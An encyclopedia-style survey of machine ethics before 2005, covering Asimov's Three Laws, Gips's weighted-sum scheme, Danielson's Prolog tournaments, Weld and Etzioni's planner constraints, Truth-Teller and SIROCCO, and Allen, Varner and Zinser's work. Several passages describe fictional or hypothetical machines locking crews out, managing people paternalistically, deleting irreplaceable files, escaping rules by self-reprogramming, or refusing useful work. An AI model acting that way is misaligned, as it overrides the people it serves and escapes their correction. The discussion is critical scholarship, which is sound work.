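# Machine ethics before the 2005 AAAI Fall Symposium: precursors and early proposals

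## Asimov's Three Laws and the origin of the term "machine ethics"

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways towards people and other machines. It became a recognised research field in autumn 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on it. The earlier literature is small and scattered. It begins with a set of rules in science fiction, continues with some programs and designs of the 1990s, and ends with a few papers in which philosophers and computer scientists asked which ethical theory a machine could follow.

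Machine ethics differs from computer ethics, which concerns how people ought to build and use computers. A company that sells its customers' medical records raises a question of computer ethics, while a care robot that must choose between waking an exhausted patient and skipping a dose of medicine raises one of machine ethics. In the introduction to their collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote that in computer ethics people are responsible for preventing misuse of the machine, whereas in machine ethics the machine has its own principles or a way of finding them. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, a paper for the 2005 symposium, Susan Leigh Anderson argued that designers who build limits into a machine out of their own moral concern are still doing computer ethics. For her, machine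 ethics begins when the machine uses principles to guide its own choices, which it shows by being able to judge a dilemma that nobody has given it before.

### Three families of ethical theory

Almost every early proposal borrows from moral philosophy. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) surveyed moral theories from the standpoint of someone who might have to program them.

Under consequentialist theories, whether an action is right depends on its results. The version that appears most often in machine ethics is hedonistic act utilitarianism, which descends from Jeremy Bentham. Under this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

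In deontological theories, some actions are required or forbidden regardless of their results. The Ten Commandments are an old example. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a more abstract example, requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal law. It rules out making a promise that one intends to break, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe promises.

Virtue-based theories start from good character and treat rules and results as secondary. Aristotle held that people acquire good character by practice, so that they become just by doing just acts.

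A deontological theory with several rules has to deal with conflicts between them. Gips imagined a robot that makes a promise and then finds that keeping it might cause someone pain. The philosopher W. D. Ross had addressed such conflicts in 1930 by treating promise-keeping and other obligations as prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. But Ross did not supply a decision procedure, a method that yields the right action when duties conflict. A person can manage without one, but a program needs some way to select an action.

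### The laws and the case for them

The best-known answer to the question of what should guide a machine came from a story writer. In 1940 Isaac Asimov, with the science fiction editor John W. Campbell, worked out three rules for fictional robots, and Asimov first published them in the story "Runaround" in March 1942. In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
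2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, as far as the First and Second Laws allow.

Asimov had grown tired of the stock plot in which robots turn on their makers, and wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers". Clarke (1993) took this aim seriously in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, and read the stories as a long thought experiment about a design.

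The Three Laws have merits as a design. By Asimov's own count they run to 61 words, short enough that anyone who works beside a robot can know what to expect of it. They are also ranked, unlike the duties on Ross's list. If a man tells a robot to beat his neighbour, the robot does not have to deliberate, because the ban on injury comes before the duty to obey. For the same reason, nobody can use it as an accomplice in a murder or a suicide. The fictional manufacturers also build the laws into the circuitry of the "positronic brain", so a robot cannot decide to break them the way a citizen can decide to break a statute.

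Clarke also credited the laws with giving no class of people special protection, not even the robot's owner, whereas most real information systems serve whoever paid for them. Anderson adds that Asimov's robots consistently keep to their principles when the people around them are giving way to fear, and she thinks the robot hero of one later story behaves better than most of the humans in it.

### How the robot in "Runaround" gets stuck

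The story that introduced the laws also contains their most famous failure. On Mercury, a robot called Speedy receives an order to fetch a substance that the human crew badly needs. The order is casual, so it has little force. The pool where the substance lies is dangerous, and Speedy's makers have given the robot an unusually strong version of the Third Law, which requires self-protection.

In Asimov's fiction, each law acts on the robot's brain as a potential, or pressure, of a definite strength. The pressure to obey stays roughly constant, while the pressure to avoid danger rises as Speedy nears the pool. Speedy approaches while the pressure to obey is stronger and backs off when the pressure to avoid danger exceeds it, so the robot ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two are equal. Clarke compares the robot to Buridan's ass, the legendary animal that starves between two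 equally attractive piles of hay. One of the men breaks the loop by walking into danger himself, which brings in the First Law's stronger pressure and overrides the other two.

The laws as written would not have produced this deadlock. Obedience ranks above self-protection, so Speedy should have gone to the pool and taken the damage. It circles because its makers replaced the ranking with weights. They had a sensible reason, since a strict ranking would sacrifice a costly robot to any idle request, but weighted duties can balance each other. A designer who wants a machine to weigh its duties therefore has to specify what it does in a tie. Clarke suggests that it should notice the tie and choose at random, an approach Asimov also adopts in his later novels. Random choice is fine for a robot at the edge of a pool, but more troubling when the tie is between two people's lives.

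### Objections to the laws

Clarke's longest criticism is that the laws' terms are ambiguous. It is unclear whether "harm" includes hurt feelings. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot decides that it does, and so tells people whatever they want to hear. The term "human being" is a bigger problem. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots try to work out whose orders deserve obedience, agree to disregard bodily shape, and conclude that they themselves are the fittest human beings around. The laws remain in force, but they now protect and serve robots. Reordering the laws would not help, because any ranking depends on what their terms mean. Courts can apply vaguely worded statutes because judges use judgment, and Clarke's point is that a robot would need the same faculty before it could apply the laws at all. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out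 of a little girl as it snatches her from the path of a tractor, a rescue that a literal reading of the ban on injury would have prevented.

The clause about inaction causes a different problem because it has no natural limit. Somebody is always at some risk, so a robot that must prevent harm always has a reason to interfere. In "Reason" (1941), a robot is sure that it can hold an energy beam steadier than the human crew can, and locks them out of the control room. Asimov tried the obvious remedy, deleting the clause, in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Robots in that story keep rescuing workers from brief and fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials obtain some robots that may not injure people but need not save them. The shortened law would still let a robot release a heavy weight above a man's head, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

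Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law" in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). It ranks above the original three and forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. A roboticist in the book immediately objects that one can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Clarke thought the change would make robots more paternalistic, since it encourages them to manage people for the general good.

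Ranking the laws settles conflicts between them but not conflicts within a single law. Two people may be in equal danger when the robot can reach only one of them, or two people may give contradictory orders with equal force. If a gunman threatens a crowd, the First Law forbids the robot both to hurt the gunman and to let the crowd die. Asimov's robots decide such cases by the number of people affected. A later story explains that judging people's talent or usefulness would take so long that it would paralyse the robot, "so we go by numbers". That may well be the right policy, but it adds consequentialist reasoning to a rule that looks deontological. Ranking the laws also doesn't help when robots lack knowledge. Clarke retells a murder in which one robot, on instruction, puts a chemical into a glass of milk and another robot serves it. The man who drinks it dies, but neither robot knew enough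 to have broken any law.

These objections all accept the aim of the laws but doubt that the laws would achieve it. James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, objected to the aim itself. He set aside questions of implementation and wrote, "These are laws for slaves." He wanted robots to behave "more like equals, more like ethical people". On its own, the slavery remark is more a protest than an argument, since a machine with no interests of its own can hardly be a slave in any meaningful sense. Anderson supplied a supporting argument, which she took from Asimov.

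"The Bicentennial Man" (1976) follows Andrew, a household robot that carves wood, earns money from it and persuades a court to grant it freedom, but the Three Laws still bind it. On the way to the library, Andrew meets some bullies, who order it to undress and then to take itself apart. It has to obey because the laws rank obedience above self-protection, and it cannot fight back because it might hurt them. It escapes only because a member of its human family arrives.

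Anderson argues against the laws whether or not machines have moral standing, that is, whether or not their interests count for their own sake. Anderson tests Andrew against criteria for standing that philosophers have proposed, among them Bentham's capacity to suffer, Kant's self-consciousness and Michael Tooley's requirement that whoever has a right to something must be able to desire it. Andrew meets most or all of them, so making it a slave is plainly wrong. If machines have no standing, Kant's argument about animals still applies. He thought animals had no standing but condemned cruelty to them because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Laws that let people abuse a humanlike machine would coarsen them in the same way, and the bullies in the story do go on to insult the human who rescues Andrew.

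The half of the argument that grants standing is sound within its limits, but Asimov designed Andrew to pass the tests, and Anderson concedes that it would be hard to show that a real machine passes them. The other half assumes that cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people, and her evidence for this is a scene in a story. It is also weaker for machines that look and act less like people. Even if the whole argument is right, a smaller repair would be to let the robot refuse orders to destroy itself. Asimov's later novels partly do this. Clarke quotes one in which robots on certain planets give the Third Law more weight against the Second, and so question any such order. But a stronger Third Law is what made Speedy circle, and no single fixed strength for that law would both protect Andrew from the bullies and keep Speedy at its work.

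In Ross's theory, duties are prima facie, meaning that none of them comes first in every case and the weight of each depends on the circumstances. The First Law, by contrast, always comes first, however slight the injury and however much depends on obeying the order. Clarke points out that a robot therefore could not supervise a nursery or a prison if that involved any discipline, and that it might have to hold back the victim of an assault to spare the attacker. Anderson rejects theories with a single absolute duty because counterexamples to them are so easy to find. She admits that Ross's theory gives the machine no decision procedure, but thinks a machine might learn one from ethicists' judgments about particular cases, as the Andersons and Chris Armen had proposed in 2004. Until such a method works, a defender of the laws can fairly say that a crude ranking gives an answer in many cases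 where a subtler theory gives none.

### What Asimov's fiction can prove

A simpler defence is that Asimov never offered the laws as engineering. He needed plots, and was relieved to find "just enough ambiguity" in the wording to keep supplying them. On this view, the critics' examples do not count against him, since he invented and published most of the failures they cite. Anderson goes further and reads "The Bicentennial Man" as Asimov's own rejection of the laws.

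Clarke accepts that the laws were a literary device, but he concludes that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea they began with and that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot. He also tried to write down the laws that the robots in the stories actually obey, and found that three were not enough. He had to add, for instance, that a robot must perform the duties in its program and may not help to build a robot free of the laws. Each addition took away some of the simplicity that had been much of the set's appeal.

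The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because writers looking for plots pick situations in which rules break down and leave out those in which they hold. The stories therefore show how rules can fail, but not how often. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, give some idea of how unrepresentative such fiction is. They had a language model recall decisions by machines in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and asked people to judge a sample of the choices. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgment 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a current model with no special rules.

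Researchers can now measure how well rules written in English work. As late as 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because they are in English and "how the heck do you program that?", but today a developer can put English rules at the start of a language model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of rules a constitution. They had a model generate rules from pictures of risky everyday scenes, then used their ASIMOV benchmark to check how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about which instructions to a robot are undesirable. Averaged over an ordinary condition and a hostile one, in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad while still obeying its constitution, agreement was 58.6% with no constitution, 75.1% with Asimov's Three Laws and 84.3% with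 the best generated constitution, which has 128 rules and almost 300,000 characters. Nearly all of the difference comes from the hostile condition; in the ordinary one the scores were 83.6%, 85.1% and 87.7%. The model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question. Ten rounds of automatic amendment, meant to repair the Three Laws case by case, lowered their average to 67.7%. Using a successor benchmark, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that the top models named the likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average, yet models broke stated physical limits, such as a maximum weight to lift, in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that by July 2026 Google was also testing whether a model asks a person when it is unsure.

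### Waldrop's call for "machine ethics"

The term "machine ethics" is older than most of this criticism. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, it apparently first appeared in "A Question of Responsibility", which the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop published in *AI Magazine* in 1987. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so programmers can choose whether to think about those values but cannot build a neutral machine. Waldrop suggested there was a need for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws.

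Waldrop saw a sign that this could be done in the work of the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell, whose model of subjective understanding showed how a hierarchy of goals could steer a program's reasoning in some directions and away from others. A programmer might then be able to write a hierarchy whose goals embody ethical concepts. This would be subtler than a list of prohibitions, because the goals would shape what the program thinks about as well as rule out some of its decisions. Someone would still have to decide which goals rank highest. Waldrop expected the hard part to be defining the ethical concepts precisely, and six years later Clarke found Asimov's laws weakest on the same point.

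Waldrop nevertheless thought the effort worthwhile, because a computer has no knowledge of people, so anyone who tries to explain right and wrong to it has to spell out what they would otherwise leave unsaid. Gips expressed the same hope in 1991, citing the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that a person does not really understand something until he can teach it to a computer.

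## Early programs and designs for computing ethics, 1991 to 2003

Moral philosophy does badly on Knuth's test. In a paper presented at a Florida workshop in May 1991 and later published in the book *Android Epistemology* (1995), Gips complained that philosophers had written many books about ethical systems without providing the detail a programmer needs. He didn't write a program, but he worked out what one would require under each family of theory. By 2003 other researchers had designed or built several ethical reasoners, none of which simply implemented a theory from his survey.

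### Gips's weighted sum

A robot that follows a consequentialist theory, Gips reasoned, needs four components:

1. a way to describe the situation in the world
2. a way to generate possible actions
3. a means of predicting the situation that each action would lead to
4. a method of scoring situations by how good they are

Any capable robot has to describe, generate and predict, and prediction alone is extremely hard. The ethics, for Gips, lies in the scoring. Most of the scoring schemes that philosophers have proposed share one form:

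Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person i would have in the situation, and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. The robot adds up wᵢpᵢ for everyone who counts and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose that three persons count and that the robot is the first of them. Outcome X would give them 5, 1 and −1, and outcome Y would give them 0, 2 and 1. The third person is currently the worst off. Gips describes several ways to set the weights, and they lead to different choices:

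| Scheme | Weights | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist: only the robot counts | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | X |
| Altruist: everyone but the robot counts | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | Y |
| Utilitarian: all count equally | 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | X |
| Extra weight for the worst off | 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 5 | Y |

With the other weights at 1, the choice changes once the third person's weight passes 2. Gips mentions one reason to set a weight that high: plain utilitarianism may produce a larger total while leaving some unfortunate people worse off. He also suspects that most people give extra weight to those they know, since few would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers abroad. Somebody has to set the weights and decide who is on the list before the robot can calculate anything. Gips asks whether the list should include fetuses, whales and robots. In this example, leaving the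 robot off the list has the same effect as making it an altruist.

Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in consequentialist theories, although they look the most "scientific" and so the easiest to program. Nobody knows how to predict people's happiness in units that can be added or even compared. The example hides this problem by supplying the numbers. If one unit on the third person's scale were really worth three on the others', a robot with equal weights ought to choose Y, so a measurement error would be indistinguishable from a moral decision to favour somebody.

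Gips had more hope for deontological theories, and picked out the ten rules of the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". A program could plausibly check an action against such a list. When rules conflict, Gert permits a violation if an impartial rational person could publicly advocate allowing it. Gips thought this reasonable but "tough to implement". Someone would still have to program the impartial person's judgment, which seems to be the hardest part.

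Aristotle's ethics reminded Gips of connectionism, the approach to AI that uses neural networks, which learn from examples and store no explicit rules. Aristotle similarly thought that citizens become just through practice. But someone must choose the examples, and a network trained on unjust acts would learn bad habits just as readily. Gips half-seriously proposed that an engineer follow Mother Teresa around and ask her the reasons for what she did.

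Gips also noted that a robot might meet moral demands that people find too hard. A strict utilitarian should skip the cinema and send the ticket money to a charity that inoculates newborns, but hardly anyone lives like that. A philanthropist could build thousands of robots that did, although Gips doubted that people would like the result. He suggested that an ethical reasoner might work better as an adviser, telling a person which action would be best and why.

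At the same workshop, Jack Adams-Webber and Ken Ford described a working system in "A Conscience for Pinocchio". Gips called it the first actual computer system of its kind that he had heard of. It drew on psychological research into ethics, so the earliest program in this literature modeled how people think about right and wrong, whereas Gips had mostly been asking how they ought to think about them.

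### Danielson's moral players

Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, wanted to show that restraint can benefit even agents that care only about themselves. If so, a designer could justify moral behaviour for a purely self-interested machine without assuming any moral premises. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built "moral robots", short programs in the logic language Prolog, and entered them in tournaments against amoral competitors.

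The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) gives typical payoffs. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

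Cooperation was known to succeed when the same players meet repeatedly. The program "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move, won two computer tournaments held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Danielson tried to devise a strategy that would beat it, and failed. But he did not count tit for tat as moral, because it gives up an immediate gain only to get a larger one later. He wanted players to cooperate even in a single encounter, and he made this possible by letting each player know the other's strategy.

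The obvious strategy for such a game came from another Canadian philosopher, David Gauthier, whose conditional cooperator works only with those who will cooperate in return. This is difficult to program because two such programs, each basing its choice on the other's, could loop forever. MacDonald (1996), in a review of the debate, explains that Danielson avoids the loop by having each program inspect the other's code for a conditional disposition without running it.

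Danielson then asked why a rational player should be kind to someone who will cooperate no matter what. His own "reciprocal cooperator" exploits such people and cooperates only with players whose cooperation is conditional. Philipps compares two merchants, one who always charges a fair price and one who charges it only to customers who bargain. With the payoffs above, one encounter with a player of each type works out as follows:

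| Player | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both kinds of discriminating cooperator beat the defector, which supports Danielson's main claim. The reciprocal cooperator scores highest, but its entire lead over Gauthier's player is the extra point it gains by exploiting the unconditional cooperator. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson answered with an evolutionary argument. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and defectors survive by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, so a society that exploits its unconditional cooperators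 will eventually be rid of its defectors too.

Philipps objected that, in human terms, the same logic would have a state get rid of asylum-seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their target. He concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed, though he took it seriously because people do argue this way in law and politics. His objection seems right, because a tournament ranks strategies by how well they score for the player, and the highest-scoring strategy here exploits those who trust.

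The problem is worse in other games, such as Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. Philipps points out that a credible threat works in Chicken as a promise does in the prisoner's dilemma, and that a player does well by bullying soft opponents and yielding to tough ones.

The philosopher Paul Viminitz raised a different doubt: a program might look transparent while hiding a treacherous part of its code. MacDonald replies that Danielson claimed only that transparent agents could cooperate, and that Danielson's simulated world makes this kind of lie impossible. That is a good defence of the simulation, but it is little help to anyone building a machine that has to deal with people, whose intentions it cannot inspect. The designer still has to decide which real situations resemble which game, and what the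 payoffs are.

### Weld and Etzioni's constraints on a planner

In *The First Law of Robotics*, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (1994), at the University of Washington, set out to give part of Asimov's First Law a precise meaning inside a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. They worried about the harm a machine could do without any self-interest. In their example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

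Their main device is a constraint called "dont-disturb". Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the plan's jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every particular instance of the condition C,

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ.

To protect files, C could be the condition "f is on backup tape or f is still a file". Whenever the planner considers a new action, it checks each effect of the action against each constraint. If it finds a threat, it has four options:

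1. **Disavow** the threat, if the effect was already true at the start.
2. **Confront** it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false when the action takes place.
3. **Evade** it, by making another part of the constraint true.
4. **Refuse** the action and look for a different one.

When a plan would delete a paper that is not on tape, the agent cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists. It also cannot confront the effect, because deletion always removes the file. It can evade the threat by copying the paper to tape first. If no safe plan exists, it refuses the order.

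The constraint forbids only new violations, so the agent may ignore every harm already present in the world. For example, if a file that ought to be private is already readable by everyone, the agent may leave it that way. A technical benefit is that any set of such constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to clean up by the end, for example by recompressing any files it had to uncompress. Dont-disturb takes priority over orders, which take priority over restore. The planner finds a safe way to reach its goal before it plans the tidying, so it may commit to a method whose mess it cannot undo even when a cleaner method was available. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attributed to most actions on a computer or in a kitchen being reversible.

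They considered giving the agent a utility function, which is essentially what Gips's formula is, but the agent would then have had to search for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan. With constraints, it can stop at the first acceptable plan. The check for harm is also quick, taking time proportional to the number of an action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

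This approach leaves the agent unable to weigh one harm against another. It would refuse to delete an unsaved shopping list even if someone's life depended on the disk space. It can recognize only the harms that people specify as conditions, so the user must still decide what "harm" means, which was Clarke's question. The method also assumes that the agent has all relevant information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni listed these assumptions and described the paper as a call to arms.

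Weld and Etzioni did not solve the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law. The constraints could be extended to other people's actions, so that the agent tries to prevent users from deleting their own files. But the agent does not know what the users are trying to do, and Weld and Etzioni guessed that they would find such vigilance "extremely annoying". The agent might also turn down useful work to spend all its time watching for danger, a practical version of the problem Asimov's robots had.

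### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, at the University of Pittsburgh, took their method from medical ethics and law, where people often argue by comparing a new problem with earlier ones. Their paper *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

In one pair of stories, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers that the star player is three months over the age limit. Truth-Teller receives each story as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for them, not as text. It classifies these using a hierarchy of about 80 relationships and a hierarchy of reasons with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding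 harm at the top.

The program works in four phases. It first aligns the cases, matching Victor's duty to disclose inexperience with Terry's reason to enforce the rules, because both are kinds of fairness. It then qualifies the reasons, strengthening Victor's because a client places great trust in a lawyer. In the marshalling phase, it selects the similarities and differences that make the best argument. Finally, it writes them up in English.

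In this case, Truth-Teller finds that one can argue either way about whether Victor or Terry has the stronger grounds for honesty. Victor owes his client more. Terry, however, would be setting an example to children, stands to lose only a small advantage by speaking up, and appears to have no selfish motive, whereas Victor might tell the truth partly to win goodwill. The program does not recommend what either man should do.

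To test the program, McLaren and Ashley had five professional ethicists score its comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. Random selection kept the researchers from presenting only the program's best work. The scores measure how sensible the experts found the comparisons, but not whether the comparisons would lead anyone to the right decision.

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, addressed a gap between principles and facts. A rule that engineers must protect the public does not settle whether a particular engineer should report a colleague's doubtful calculation. Defining the rule so exactly that a program could deduce the answer is very difficult, perhaps impossible. But when experts explain their decisions, they link principles to particular facts. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, treats these links as a definition by example, which grows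 as the experts decide more cases. McLaren and Ashley, who had studied hundreds of opinions on professional ethics, had proposed the idea in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*. Given a new case, SIROCCO uses the links to retrieve principles and past cases that may be relevant.

McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version of itself that lacked the information linking principles to facts, and with a program that searched the full text of the cases without such information. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases better than both. These comparisons are more informative than Truth-Teller's scores because they show which part of the design improved the predictions. Still, a system that learns relevance from experts' past explanations will tend to miss whatever those experts overlooked.

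Neither program issues verdicts, by design. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), McLaren explained that ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction, that no ethical theory is universally accepted, and that programming any of them requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. His programs follow Gips's suggestion of a machine that advises, and leave the decision to the person. The programs still contain moral assumptions. When Truth-Teller counts Terry's unselfishness as strengthening the case for honesty, it applies a rule about motives that its designers chose and that a strict consequentialist would reject.

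Someone also had to turn each story into a network before Truth-Teller could start. Language models can now do much of that work. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber use them to extract nine types of component, including roles, obligations and actions, from the text of professional ethics cases. The purpose of such systems has changed less than the method. According to *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, the system is meant to help professionals decide, "not to replace human judgment".

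### Machines more capable than people

All these designs assume that people can check or correct the machine. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall dropped that assumption. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he argued that special rules for protecting humans would not restrain a machine smarter than its makers, because it could find loopholes or reprogram itself. He wanted machines to have a conscience that they would value for their own sake. He thought human moral codes evolved because they made societies prosper, even when they went against individual self-interest, so an intelligent machine living among others should see the point of having one. But by his own account a code spreads partly by making a society numerous and militarily powerful, and a code could do that for a society of machines without protecting the weaker humans beside it. Hall also claimed that if people can build machines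 morally better than themselves, they have a duty to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who like Hall had no program to test, asked a similar question in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) about an AI that can rewrite its own code. He proposed making benevolence the goal from which its other goals derive, so that the AI would have no reason to remove it.

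## Allen, Varner and Zinser on artificial moral agents, 2000

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether a computer could follow an ethical theory at all. The title plays on Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*.

In an interview in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled how the paper came about. An AI journal had just invited him to write an article, and a leading AI researcher had drawn up a list of topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen was a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken graduate courses in computer science. He was not an ethicist, so he took his ideas to Varner, a colleague who was. He began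 with the technical question of whether anyone could compute what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires.

Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, credits Allen, Varner and Zinser's paper with coining the phrase "artificial moral agent", or AMA, for a future system that is sensitive to moral considerations as it carries out its tasks. Allen compares "artificial" here to its use in "artificial sweetener", where it signals that the engineered product differs from the natural one and that people shaped it. Some critics dislike the word "agent" because applying it to a machine may help the machine's makers escape responsibility for what it does. Allen takes the worry seriously but thinks the odd phrase might make users more wary of overestimating the machine. He offers no evidence for that, and the opposite effect seems about as likely.

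The term "artificial moral agent" covers a wide range of machines. Allen and Wallach later called a machine's morality "operational" when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and chosen the right responses in advance, as they might for a drug pump with a fixed maximum dose. They called it "functional" when the machine has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation for itself and respond to them. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but agreed that an engineer can work on acceptable behaviour without knowing the answer.

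### Two obstacles

Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) argue that anyone who wants to build an artificial moral agent from moral philosophy faces two obstacles. Ethicists disagree about which theory is right, so they would give a programmer conflicting specifications. And if the programmer picks one theory, it may be impossible to compute what it requires.

Allen later played down the disagreement about ethics. He argued that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train, and that most machines that make harmful decisions cannot take even uncontroversial harms into account. But he conceded that people disagree about what counts as a harm and when it is acceptable to cause one.

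Consequentialist theories are the hardest to compute. Gips had already called prediction hard. Allen, Varner and Zinser make the stronger objection that an action's consequences go on indefinitely and the theory gives no reason to stop counting them. Suppose that action A brings 10 units of benefit in its first year and a loss of 4 in every later year, while action B brings 1 unit every year. A leads by 10 to 1 after one year and by 6 to 2 after two, but B leads by 3 to 2 after three, and some distant effect of A could reverse the order again. A programmer must stop the calculation somewhere, and where it stops can decide which action counts as right. Allen later used the term "computational black hole" for this kind of problem, in which a machine can never gather and process all the information its rules require.

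People do not calculate endlessly either, and Allen, Wallach and Smit used this to ask philosophers how an ethical theory can be a sufficient guide for human beings if nobody can implement it as a program. Many consequentialists answer that the theory is a standard of what makes actions right, and recommend that people follow rules of thumb and good habits to meet it. A machine could do the same. Its designers would still have to show that the chosen rules lead to good results, which takes some forecasting, but they could do that work in advance and check it against experience.

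Kant's categorical imperative looks easier to compute because it does not depend on results. A machine would have to state its maxim, imagine everyone acting on it, and check whether it could still will the action. For example, a delivery robot might consider cutting through a hospital ward to save time. If everyone did this whenever it saved time, the ward would be jammed and the short cut would save no time, so the maxim fails. But the maxim "cut through the ward when it is empty at three in the morning" probably passes. The verdict depends on how the robot describes its maxim, and the robot needs some way to pick the honest description from an unlimited number. It also has to know a great deal about how people would react if everyone acted on the maxim, so the forecasting problem returns. Despite these difficulties, Powers later considered how a computer might process Kant's imperative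 in *Machines and Moral Reasoning*.

### Learning and evolution

A designer can also let a machine acquire morality without programming in a moral theory, either through learning from experience or through simulated evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. Danielson's tournaments had already inspired evolutionary work. Allen, Wallach and Smit later called both methods "bottom-up" and the programming of an explicit theory "top-down".

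Wallach sees two practical problems with the bottom-up route. Learning and evolution are slow, even in a computer that can run through many generations in seconds. It is also unclear what the process should reward. A designer who could define moral success precisely enough to select for it would already have solved much of the top-down route's problem. Human upbringing is also weak evidence that training works, since, as Allen, Wallach and Smit point out, it often fails. Unlike children, however, machines would not each need training, because engineers could copy the software of a single well-educated machine.

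In an early experiment, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify short descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. Wallach calls the results mixed and reports that such a network would probably need top-down principles to be accurate and to give reasons for its verdicts. More recently, Haas argued in *Passing the Moral Turing Test* that principles from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can describe how people come to value things and so help designers build systems with similar values.

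In the 2000 paper, Allen, Varner and Zinser describe top-down methods as "safer" because they promise an ideal standard for the machine's conduct. This holds only if the designers have chosen the right standard and written it down correctly. A more dependable advantage, which Allen gives in the interview, is that explicit rules show which principles the machine is built to follow, and people can use them to explain its decisions afterwards. However, few rules are specific enough to apply unambiguously in every situation. For example, "Never borrow a tool without asking" is a good rule in ordinary circumstances, but not when somebody needs the tool in an emergency. A trained system can respond to situations that nobody foresaw, but once it is complex, people often cannot tell why it acted as it did.

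Allen himself prefers a hybrid. Training would give the machine sound immediate reactions, and principles would let it review the outcome and retrain itself when it learned that it had hurt someone. He compares this to Aristotle's account of virtue. He also admits that the review is very hard to build and may be where the project becomes science fiction.

### From the moral Turing test to the comparative version

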